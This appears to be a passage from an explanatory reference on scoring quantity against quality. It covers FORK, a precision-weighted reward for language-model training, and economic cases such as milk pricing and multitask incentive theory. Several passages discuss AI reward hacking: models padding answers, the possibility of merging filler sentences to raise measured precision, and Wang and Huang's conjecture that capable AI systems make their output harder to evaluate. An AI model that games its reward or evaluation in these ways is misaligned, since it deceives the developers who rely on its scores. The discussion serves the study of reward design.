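Ryu and colleagues designed a reward called FORK, which combines recall with a measure of precision. Precision here means the share of an answer's sentences that are both necessary and factually correct:

precision = (number of necessary and correct sentences)/(number of sentences)

A language model grader first splits the answer into units of about a sentence each, leaving out greetings and headings. It then marks each unit as correct or wrong, and any factual error makes the unit wrong.

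To decide which sentences are necessary, the grader identifies those that help satisfy each checklist item and divides one point equally among them. It then adds up each sentence's shares across all items. A sentence counts as necessary if its total reaches a threshold that the grader sets for that answer.

Suppose an answer has four sentences that all recommend antihistamines, and one of them also contains the only warning about drowsiness. That sentence gets a credit of 1.25 and the other three get 0.25 each. With a threshold of 0.5, only one of the four is necessary, so precision is 25% even if all four are true. If the model deletes the other three, precision rises to 100% and recall stays the same.

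When a question calls for a list, several sentences may each legitimately supply part of one item, so the grader can lower the threshold. The grader is also instructed to strike out any later sentence that only repeats an earlier one.

FORK combines precision P and recall R in a weighted harmonic mean:

(1 + β²)PR/(β²P + R)

When β is 1, precision and recall count equally, and a larger β gives more weight to recall. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers. An answer with 90% recall and 10% precision has the same ordinary average as an answer with 50% on both, but the first answer's harmonic mean is only 18%, so covering a few more items can't make up for a page of filler.

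Ryu and colleagues also trained a model on the ordinary average. Its precision was slightly higher than with the harmonic mean (55.3% compared with 53.2%), but its recall was lower (26.2% compared with 32.5%) because precision was easier to raise.

### What FORK changed

The next table compares FORK with other rewards on medical questions. Universal Rubrics adds two items to every checklist, one requiring everything in the answer to be necessary and one requiring it to be correct. OnlineRubrics writes new items during training, after comparing the model's current answers with the original model's. Holistic Preference drops the formula and has the grader choose between the two answers, considering coverage, correctness and necessity. The last column gives win rates on HealthBench, a separate set of health questions.

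| Reward | Recall (%) | Precision (%) | Length (original = 1) | Win rate (%) | HealthBench win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.6 | 46.6 | 1.0 | – | – |
| Recall only | 35.7 | 25.5 | 3.8 | 3.1 | 7.1 |
| Universal Rubrics | 37.6 | 27.6 | 3.5 | 4.3 | 18.5 |
| OnlineRubrics | 38.7 | 26.8 | 3.6 | 10.6 | 22.1 |
| Holistic Preference | 27.5 | 47.5 | 1.5 | 65.4 | 71.6 |
| FORK, β = 1 | 32.5 | 53.2 | 1.5 | 68.0 | 74.1 |

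Ryu and colleagues report that FORK had a win rate of 68.0% on the medical questions and 74.1% on HealthBench, compared with 10.6% and 22.1% for OnlineRubrics, the best of the checklist methods. The gain over plain recall was even larger. FORK's answers were also 2.6 times shorter than those from plain recall, but recall was about three percentage points lower. With β = 1.25, recall matched that of the plain reward and answers were 2.1 times shorter.

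Telling the grader to check for padding had very little effect. Under Universal Rubrics, necessity is one item among many in a weighted sum, so a model can fail it and gain more than it lost by satisfying others. FORK checks every sentence for necessity, and low precision lowers the whole score.

Holistic Preference comes closer to FORK. Its win rates are only about three points lower, even though it doesn't divide answers into sentences or share credit. FORK has a clearer advantage in recall, at 32.5% compared with 27.5%. A developer who cared only about which answer a judge preferred could reasonably choose Holistic Preference, the simpler method.

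The improvement is also smaller when measured against the original model. On GPT-5.4's seven-point scale, FORK answers scored lower than the original's for factual correctness (4.81 against 4.90) and conciseness (4.49 against 5.58). They won mainly because they were more complete and safer. On science questions, where plain recall had made answers only 1.7 times as long, FORK raised the win rate from 38.6% to 61.5%.

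### Judging what is necessary

Ryu and colleagues identify necessity as the hardest thing to judge. On 40 answers, they compared five possible graders with the majority view of three leading models (GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5). The grader they chose had a correlation of 0.70 with that view on factual correctness, but only 0.53 on necessity. None of the five exceeded 0.58 on necessity.

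The researchers expected credit sharing to help identify unnecessary sentences, because the grader only has to match sentences to checklist items and set a threshold. They tested this on 40 answers with 723 sentences by deleting the sentences identified this way, a few at a time. Recall hardly fell until 40% of all sentences were gone. When they instead deleted sentences that the grader had been asked directly to identify as unnecessary, recall fell steadily from the start.

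The method had marked 51% of sentences as unnecessary, so some of the later deletions probably removed useful content. The test also relies on the same checklist that defined which sentences were necessary. If the checklist omits a warning about a rare drug interaction, deleting a sentence that gives one doesn't lower recall, even though a doctor might consider it the most important sentence in the answer.

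### Cutting an answer into units

Precision is a share of sentences, so it depends on where sentences begin and end. An answer with six good sentences and four sentences of filler has a precision of 60%. If the model joins the filler into one long sentence with semicolons, without changing the words, six of seven sentences are good and precision rises to 86%. Splitting good sentences could also raise precision, but two halves that count toward the same checklist item have to share its credit, and both may fall below the threshold. Measuring the share of words instead would largely remove these incentives.

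Ryu and colleagues don't report any model doing this, but they did test treating each line, rather than each sentence, as a unit, using a simpler version of FORK in which the grader judges necessity directly.

| Reward | Recall (%) | Win rate (%) | Length (original = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler FORK, sentences | 33.8 | 44.0 | 1.8 |
| Simpler FORK, lines | 35.7 | 37.8 | 2.4 |
| Recall only | 35.7 | 3.1 | 3.8 |

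The sentence and line versions both did far better than recall alone, so most of the benefit doesn't depend on the exact unit. But answers were a third longer when the units were lines rather than sentences. A line can hold several sentences, so a model may be able to add filler to a useful line without creating another unit. The researchers preferred sentences because line breaks divided the text inconsistently. They didn't repeat the test with the full version of FORK.

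### Changing the judge

The win rates depend on a language model's judgments, so Ryu and colleagues repeated the comparison with other judges. When the grader from training replaced GPT-5.4, FORK still had the highest win rates of the methods they compared. This check is weak on its own because FORK had trained its model to score well with that grader.

They also gave the judge a different set of instructions, taken from the OnlineRubrics paper. The table shows win rates on the medical questions under both sets. Offline Criteria and Online Criteria are versions of FORK that measure precision against criteria written for each question, before and during training respectively.

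| Reward | Length (original = 1) | Win rate, first instructions (%) | Win rate, second instructions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FORK, β = 1 | 1.5 | 68.0 | 84.8 |
| Holistic Preference | 1.5 | 65.4 | 80.8 |
| Simpler FORK | 1.8 | 44.0 | 84.6 |
| Online Criteria | 2.8 | 14.3 | 65.2 |
| Offline Criteria | 2.8 | 20.7 | 88.6 |

FORK does well under both sets of instructions, which supports the claim that its answers are better than the original model's. The comparison between methods is much less stable. Offline Criteria, whose answers are nearly twice as long as FORK's, won a fifth of its comparisons under the first set and almost nine tenths under the second, where it overtook FORK with β = 1. The second set evidently made the judge more tolerant of length. Ryu and colleagues left plain recall and the other checklist methods out of the second test because they had done badly in the first, so nobody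 knows how much the new instructions would have helped them.

No one has checked either set of instructions against the choices of patients or doctors. If patients and doctors share the preference for long answers that Wang and colleagues describe in human raters, they might agree more with the second judge than the first.

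## When multiplying quantity by quality removes the incentive to add filler

A creamery that pays for fat, a carbon market that weights each gas by its warming effect and a planner who multiplies hectares by habitat condition all correct for quality by multiplying each amount by a quality score and adding up the results. This doesn't always remove the incentive to add filler. A farmer who watered his milk gained nothing when the creamery paid for fat, but he gained a little under the Canadian formula that added two to the fat percentage. Whether filler raises the total depends on how fast the quality score falls as filler is added, as the following calculation, which is this reference's own, shows.

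### What a kilogram of filler earns

Suppose a lot contains v kilograms of valued material and f kilograms of filler. Its total mass is M = v + f and its grade is g = v/M. The buyer gives the lot a score of

S = M × q(g)

points, where q(g) is the quality score for material of grade g.

Adding a kilogram of filler raises the mass by one kilogram, which earns q(g) points. It also lowers the grade of the whole lot by about g/M. If q′(g) is the slope of the quality score at that grade, the lower grade costs M × q′(g) × g/M points, which simplifies to g × q′(g). The net change per kilogram of filler is therefore

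q(g) − g × q′(g)

Adding free filler is profitable when this rate is positive. If filler costs c per kilogram and the buyer pays p per point, adding it is profitable when p times the rate is greater than c.

Adding filler equal to 1% of a lot's mass lowers its grade by about 1%, so there is an incentive to add free filler if that drop in grade lowers the quality score by less than 1%.

The formula gives the effect of a small addition. For a large one, note that M = v/g, so the score is also

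S = v × q(g)/g

Suppose a score multiplies total quantity by a quality factor q(g), where g is the grade, or the share of the total that is valued material. A supplier with a fixed amount of valued material and free filler scores highest at the grade where q(g)/g is highest. If q(g)/g never falls as the grade rises, adding filler cannot raise the score.

### Five quality scores compared

A supplier has 100 kg of valued material and mixes in 100 kg of free filler, which lowers the grade from 1 to 0.5. The pure material scores 100 points under every quality score in this table.

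| Quality score | Points for the mixture | Points per extra kilogram of filler | Best choice if filler is free |
|---|---|---|---|
| g | 100 | 0 | Filler makes no difference |
| √g | 141 | √g/2 | Keep adding filler |
| g² | 50 | −g² | Add none |
| 0.2 + 0.8g | 120 | 0.2 | Keep adding filler |
| 1 if g is at least 0.9, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1 until the grade reaches 0.9 | Dilute to exactly 0.9, for 111 points |

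With the square root, the score is √(v × M), so a supplier can double it by adding enough filler to quadruple the mass. The cost of filler eventually makes adding more unprofitable, but perhaps not soon. If the buyer pays 10 per point and filler costs 1 per kilogram, adding filler is profitable until the grade falls to 0.04. A supplier with 100 kg of pure material would therefore add 2,400 kg of filler and deliver 2,500 kg. He would collect 5,000 and have 2,600 left after paying for the filler, compared with 1,000 for the pure material alone.

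A score of 0.2 + 0.8g per kilogram, where g is the grade, gives filler a fifth of the credit of valued material at any grade. If each point pays 10, a kilogram of filler earns 2. A supplier will therefore keep adding filler that costs 1 per kilogram for as long as the buyer accepts deliveries, but won't add any that costs 3. The Canadian cheese factories' formula had the same form, with a constant of 0.02.

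The pass mark works like the limit on broken kernels in No. 2 corn. A supplier who starts with 100 kg and dilutes it to exactly 0.9 delivers 100/0.9, or about 111 kg.

Squaring the grade makes filler unprofitable even when it is free, but it also penalizes honest suppliers of low-grade material. A supplier whose ore has a natural grade of 0.5 gets 50 points for 200 kg, while another gets 100 points for 100 kg of pure material, although both deliver the same amount of valued material.

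### Why the score has to be a straight line

Suppliers can also change the total by merging or dividing the lots they already have, unless q is a straight line.

To see why, take g kilograms of pure valued material and 1 − g kilograms of pure filler. As separate lots they score g × q(1) + (1 − g) × q(0). Mixed together they make one kilogram of grade g, which scores q(g). If mixing is to make no difference for any value of g, then

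q(g) = q(0) + g × (q(1) − q(0))

which is the equation of a straight line.

Any straight line will do. If q(g) = a + bg, then the total score is

S = aM + bv

and both the total mass M and the valued mass v stay the same when the supplier rearranges the lots.

The formula also shows that each kilogram of filler adds *a* points to the score. Filler adds nothing only if *a* is zero, which means the line passes through zero. The score is then *bv*, proportional to the amount of valued material.

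If the buyer deducts a charge for each unit of quantity, the supplier loses money on filler. Irish co-operatives do this when they pay for the fat and protein in milk and subtract a charge for each litre.

A positive a can also be right if the filler is worth something to the buyer. Suppose a mill can sell broken kernels as animal feed for a fifth of the price of whole ones. If it pays suppliers according to a score of 0.2 + 0.8g, it pays the correct price for both, and a supplier who adds broken kernels gets only their value as feed. In Hennessy's model of purifying and blending, even material of zero quality can have a price.

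Hennessy's model also suggests that competition can straighten a curved price schedule. If retailers pay more than proportionally for high quality, and processors can separate a mixture into its best and worst parts at no cost, processors will bid for a raw lot according to the value of its parts. That value rises in a straight line with the share of good material. More generally, Hennessy found that when processing costs nothing, making the most of the material leads to straight-line prices for raw lots. But real processing costs money, and competition cannot straighten a curve in a formula that a government or a software developer has fixed.

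### How a curve brings back gains from splitting

A supplier judged on mass alone has no reason to divide material into more lots. That changes if the buyer multiplies each lot's mass by a nonlinear score for its average grade, because the total then depends on which material goes into which lot.

Suppose the buyer scores each lot by multiplying its mass in kilograms by g², the square of its average grade. A supplier's 200 kg heap with an average grade of 0.5 scores 50 points. Sorting it into two equal lots with grades of 0.8 and 0.2 raises the total to 68, with 64 points from the first lot and 4 from the second. Separating it completely into valued material and filler raises the total to 100. The supplier can therefore justify spending up to the value of 50 points on complete separation, even though it produces no more valued material.

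A score that flattens out, such as the square root, rewards mixing instead, as the convex discounts on dockage did.

Miao and Hennessy worked out that if the price of wheat rises ever more steeply with protein, a farmer whose grain varies a lot can earn more than a neighbour with the same weight and average protein, because the farmer gains more from sorting the grain. If the price rises less and less steeply, both do best to sell their wheat unsorted, and they earn the same.

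They also estimated the value of a sensor that sorts wheat during the harvest. In preliminary simulations with American prices, a typical grower of hard red winter wheat would pay 5.6 cents a bushel for the service, and a grower of hard red spring wheat 4.8 cents. Growers can also take advantage of a price schedule with simple equipment. Sivaraman, Lyford and Brorsen (2002), in *A General Framework for Grain Blending and Segregation*, found that two bins were enough to get most of the benefit of sorting hard red winter wheat by protein.

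Some of that benefit may be real. Bakers want high-protein wheat for bread, and a baker who can buy it separately may be better off than one who can only buy a blend. If the buyer's benefit is curved, a score with the same curve rewards the sorting or mixing the buyer would want, but if only the score is curved, that work is wasted.

A straight-line score also handles honest test errors well. If a lot's true grade is 0.5 and the test is equally likely to read 0.4 or 0.6, the score is right on average. With g², the average of 0.16 and 0.36 is 0.26 instead of 0.25, so the supplier gets 4% more than an exact test would give him.

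### When the test counts filler as valued material

Paying a price per kilogram proportional to measured quality removes the incentive to add filler only if the test can distinguish filler from the valued material. Suppose the test counts each kilogram of some additive as k kilograms of valued material. A supplier paid p per kilogram of valued material then earns p × k for each kilogram of additive, and profits if the additive costs less than p × k per kilogram. For melamine in the dairies' nitrogen test for protein, k was about 4.

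Changing how the quality factor q depends on measured grade does little to discourage additives that make the grade look higher, because any score that rewards a supplier for a higher grade also rewards him for using them. Squaring the grade makes this worse, because it increases the reward for raising the measured grade of material that is already fairly pure.

An optimiser can therefore either improve the product or interfere with the test. In the theoretical preprint *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) apply this choice to AI systems. They conjecture that a system puts all its effort into its work until it reaches a certain level of capability, and beyond that spends some of its effort on making its output harder to evaluate. They reason that each further unit of effort improves the work by less, while the gains from a weaker evaluation grow.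 They haven't proved this, and they describe their assumptions as plausible but open to doubt.

### When the weights don't match worth or cost

Buyers often want several things. They can add them up as

S = r₁v₁ + r₂v₂ + …

where each v is the amount of one good and each r is its weight. Filler still earns nothing, but cheap bulk can return because an optimiser with a limited budget makes whichever good earns the most points per unit of cost.

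Suppose product A costs 1 per kilogram and is worth 2 to the buyer, while product B costs 4 and is worth 12. On a budget of 1,000, the optimiser can make 1,000 kg of A, worth 2,000, or 250 kg of B, worth 3,000. If the objective weights each kilogram by its worth to the buyer, the optimiser makes B, as the buyer would want. If the buyer underestimates B and weights it at 7, B earns only 1.75 points per unit of cost, compared with 2 for A, so the optimiser makes only A.

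Any weight above 8 for B gives the right result, so the weight doesn't have to be exact. But the outcome changes completely at 8, and the buyer can't find that threshold without knowing what both goods cost to make.

Weights that are right about worth can still cause trouble if the payment is far above the cost, as it was for burning HFC-23.

Wang and Huang propose an index of which aspects of quality an AI system will neglect or overdo. Their model has an agent that divides a limited amount of effort between several aspects of its work, only some of which the evaluation measures. For each measured aspect, the index is

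D = λ × r/w + (1 − λ)

where r is the weight in the evaluation, w is the true worth to the designer, and λ is the extent to which the evaluation, rather than the designer's real aims, drives the agent's behaviour. If r equals w, the index is 1. An aspect that the evaluation leaves out has an index of 1 − λ, the lowest possible. Under these assumptions, and if effort is equally productive everywhere, the agent gives the unmeasured aspects less effort than the designer would want.

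Wang and Huang use the index to explain long answers from language models. If reward models credit length more highly than the designer does, length has an index above 1, and Wang and Huang predict that the language model will write too much. But the formula requires every aspect to have some positive worth, so it doesn't cover pure filler, for which w is zero.

Their claim that a measured aspect with an index above 1 always gets too much effort is also too strong. Suppose three aspects are equally valuable, with w = 1 for each, and the benefit of effort grows with its square root. The best division gives each aspect a third of the effort. Let λ be 0.5, and let two of the aspects have evaluation weights of 2 and 10 while the third is unmeasured. Their indices are 1.5, 5.5 and 0.5. The agent puts 92% of its effort into the aspect with a weight of 10 and only 7% into the one with a weight of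 2, although the latter's index is above 1. Because all the aspects draw on the same effort, one gets too much only if its index is high relative to the others.

The index is attractive because developers can inspect a reward model and calculate r, which an employer can't do with a manager's opinion of the staff. Developers still have to estimate w by asking people what they value, and Wang and Huang leave experiments to future work.

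### When the parts are worth more together

Adding up scores for separate parts ignores how the parts fit together, however well the buyer has chosen the weights. A lock and its key may be worth 10 points together and almost nothing apart. If a buyer gives 5 points for each lock and 5 for each key, a supplier can earn 5,000 points with a thousand keys and no locks. Lowering the credit for keys makes sending only locks more attractive. The buyer could give points for matching pairs instead, but would then be judging whole sets and would have to check again whether a supplier could gain by dividing or combining them.

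Written answers have this problem too. The facts about immigration law that padded the answer about Leon Wildes were true, but whether they were worth including depended on the question and the rest of the answer.

### When to reward quantity less

All three problems can make a quality score unreliable, and a buyer who can't fix the score may do better to weaken the reward for quantity. The standard argument for this is in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991). The paper tries to explain why so many employees get a fixed wage even when their employer could easily measure part of what they do.

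In the basic version of their model, a worker divides effort between quantity, which the employer can measure with some random error, and quality, which nobody can measure. The employer pays a fixed sum plus a rate α for each unit of measured quantity. The best rate is

α = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ² × (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on quantity and on quality, respectively. The C terms describe how the worker's cost of effort changes, and the ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is the effort on quality that he gives up for each extra unit he puts into quantity. The denominator accounts for risk through r, the worker's dislike of an uncertain income, and σ², the variance of the measurement error, so the best rate is lower when the measurement is noisier.

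If quantity can be measured exactly, the denominator in the formula for the best rate of pay for quantity is 1. Suppose an extra unit of effort on quantity is worth 10 to the employer, and one on quality is worth 8. If the worker gives up half a unit of effort on quality for each extra unit on quantity, the best rate is 10 − 4, or 6. If the extra unit of effort on quality is worth 20 instead, the best rate is zero. Above 20 the rate is negative, and the employer would ideally charge the worker for producing more.

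Holmstrom and Milgrom found that a fixed wage can be best even for a worker who doesn't mind risk. Their example is a builder remodelling a house, whose client can measure whether he finishes on time but not how careful he is. The builder will do a certain amount of work without a bonus and doesn't mind how he divides it between speed and care, so he follows the client's wishes. Even the smallest bonus for punctuality makes him put all his effort into finishing on time, so the client should offer no bonus if the job is worthless without care.

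### Comparing a weak reward with a poor quality score

An employer might instead keep the reward for quantity and add one for quality, using whatever test is available. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model shows when this is a mistake. The following example uses the model's structure with invented numbers.

A worker willingly works 40 hours and finds hours spent on quantity and quality equally tiring. Hours beyond 40 cost him half their square, so ten extra hours cost 50. The employer gains 20 × √(hours on quantity × hours on quality), which is zero if the worker neglects either. The employer can measure quantity exactly, but the quality test is noisy, and the uncertainty it adds to the worker's pay costs him 4.5 times the square of the pay rate for quality. The table shows the joint gain, which is the employer's gain minus the worker's costs.

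| Rate for quantity | Rate for quality | Quality test | Hours worked | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | None | 40 | 400 |
| 10 | 0 | None | 50 | −50 |
| 10 | 10 | Exact | 50 | 450 |
| 10 | 10 | Noisy | 50 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | Noisy | 41 | 405 |

The two rates have to be equal in this example, or the worker will spend all his time on whichever task pays more. Strong rewards are worthwhile with an exact quality test, but with the noisy test the same rewards eliminate the whole gain. The employer then does best by cutting both rates to 1, which gives a joint gain of 405, only 5 more than under a fixed wage. If the test costs more than 5 to run, the employer should drop both rewards.

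The errors here are random, whereas a dishonest supplier causes errors on purpose. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that the model can cover deliberate errors too. If a worker can distort the measure through wasted effort, a stronger reward encourages both real work and distortion, so the employer has to balance the two. Holmstrom and Milgrom also mention a related result by the economist George Baker, in which the employer weakens the incentives because the accounting system gives the wrong weights to different sources of profit.

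### A test in five Chinese factories

*Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2015) tested the basic prediction with 126 workers at five firms in Fujian that made clocks, alarms and GPS devices. The workers could earn an output bonus worth about 40% of their basic pay during some periods. Managers inspected quality only lightly and couldn't tell who had made a faulty item. The researchers hired inspectors who secretly checked every unit and recorded who had made it.

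With the bonus, hourly output rose by 16.2% and the defect rate by 72.4%. Among workers whose basic pay was a flat hourly wage, output rose by 29.0% and the defect rate by 97.0%. Among workers already on piece rates, output rose by only 3.7%, and the increase in the defect rate was not statistically significant. The published version, Hong and colleagues (2018), also reports a significant loss of quality only for workers on a flat wage.

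The workers on a flat wage behaved as the model predicts, but the firms didn't necessarily lose out as a result. Based on the overall averages, the number of good units still rose unless more than about 16% of units had been defective before the bonus. Whether the bonus was worth paying depends on how much a faulty clock costs the firm.

Earlier studies gave mixed results, and many found little or no loss of quality. Hong and colleagues suggest this is because workers in those studies usually knew somebody could see the quality of their work. An earlier experiment in one of the same factories supports this explanation. Managers could observe the quality of the work, and a bonus for output did not lower that quality.

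### Limits of the model

The argument for a fixed wage assumes that people do some useful work without a reward for each unit. This assumption is reasonable for many employees. In the Fujian experiment, a letter of encouragement with no money attached raised output by 9%. The assumption is less reasonable for a merchant who sells grain to strangers. If a buyer offered a fixed sum per delivery, the merchant would send as little grain as possible.

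Training a language model is closer to employment in this respect. The penalty for moving away from the original model weakens the reward, and with no reward at all the developer still gets the original model's answers. If those answers are already good, a developer who distrusts the reward model can increase the penalty and accept a smaller improvement.

The model also assumes in most of its applications that effort on quantity takes effort away from quality. If the two go together, as when careful preparation makes a job both faster and better, C₁₂ is negative and the formula gives a higher reward for quantity. In the Fujian study, quantity and quality clearly competed, at least for workers on a flat wage, but this has to be checked for each kind of work.

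Pay in the model is also linear, with the same rate for every unit. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed in earlier work that linear pay is best when a worker adjusts his effort continuously and can see his results so far. They think it suits pay over a month, a quarter or perhaps a year, and admit to stretching the model beyond that.

Besides changing the rates, employers can sometimes give easily measured tasks to one person and hard-to-measure tasks to another, and strongly reward only the easily measured work. A factory, for example, can hire one person to run a machine and another to maintain it. This division seldom works for the quantity and quality of a single product, as Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledge, because the same person can always work faster and take less care.

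They also treat restrictions as a substitute for rewards that is most useful where performance is hard to assess. The American ban on adding water to grain and the English trading rules for habitat are restrictions of this kind. Neither requires a better measure of quality, but somebody has to catch the people who break them.
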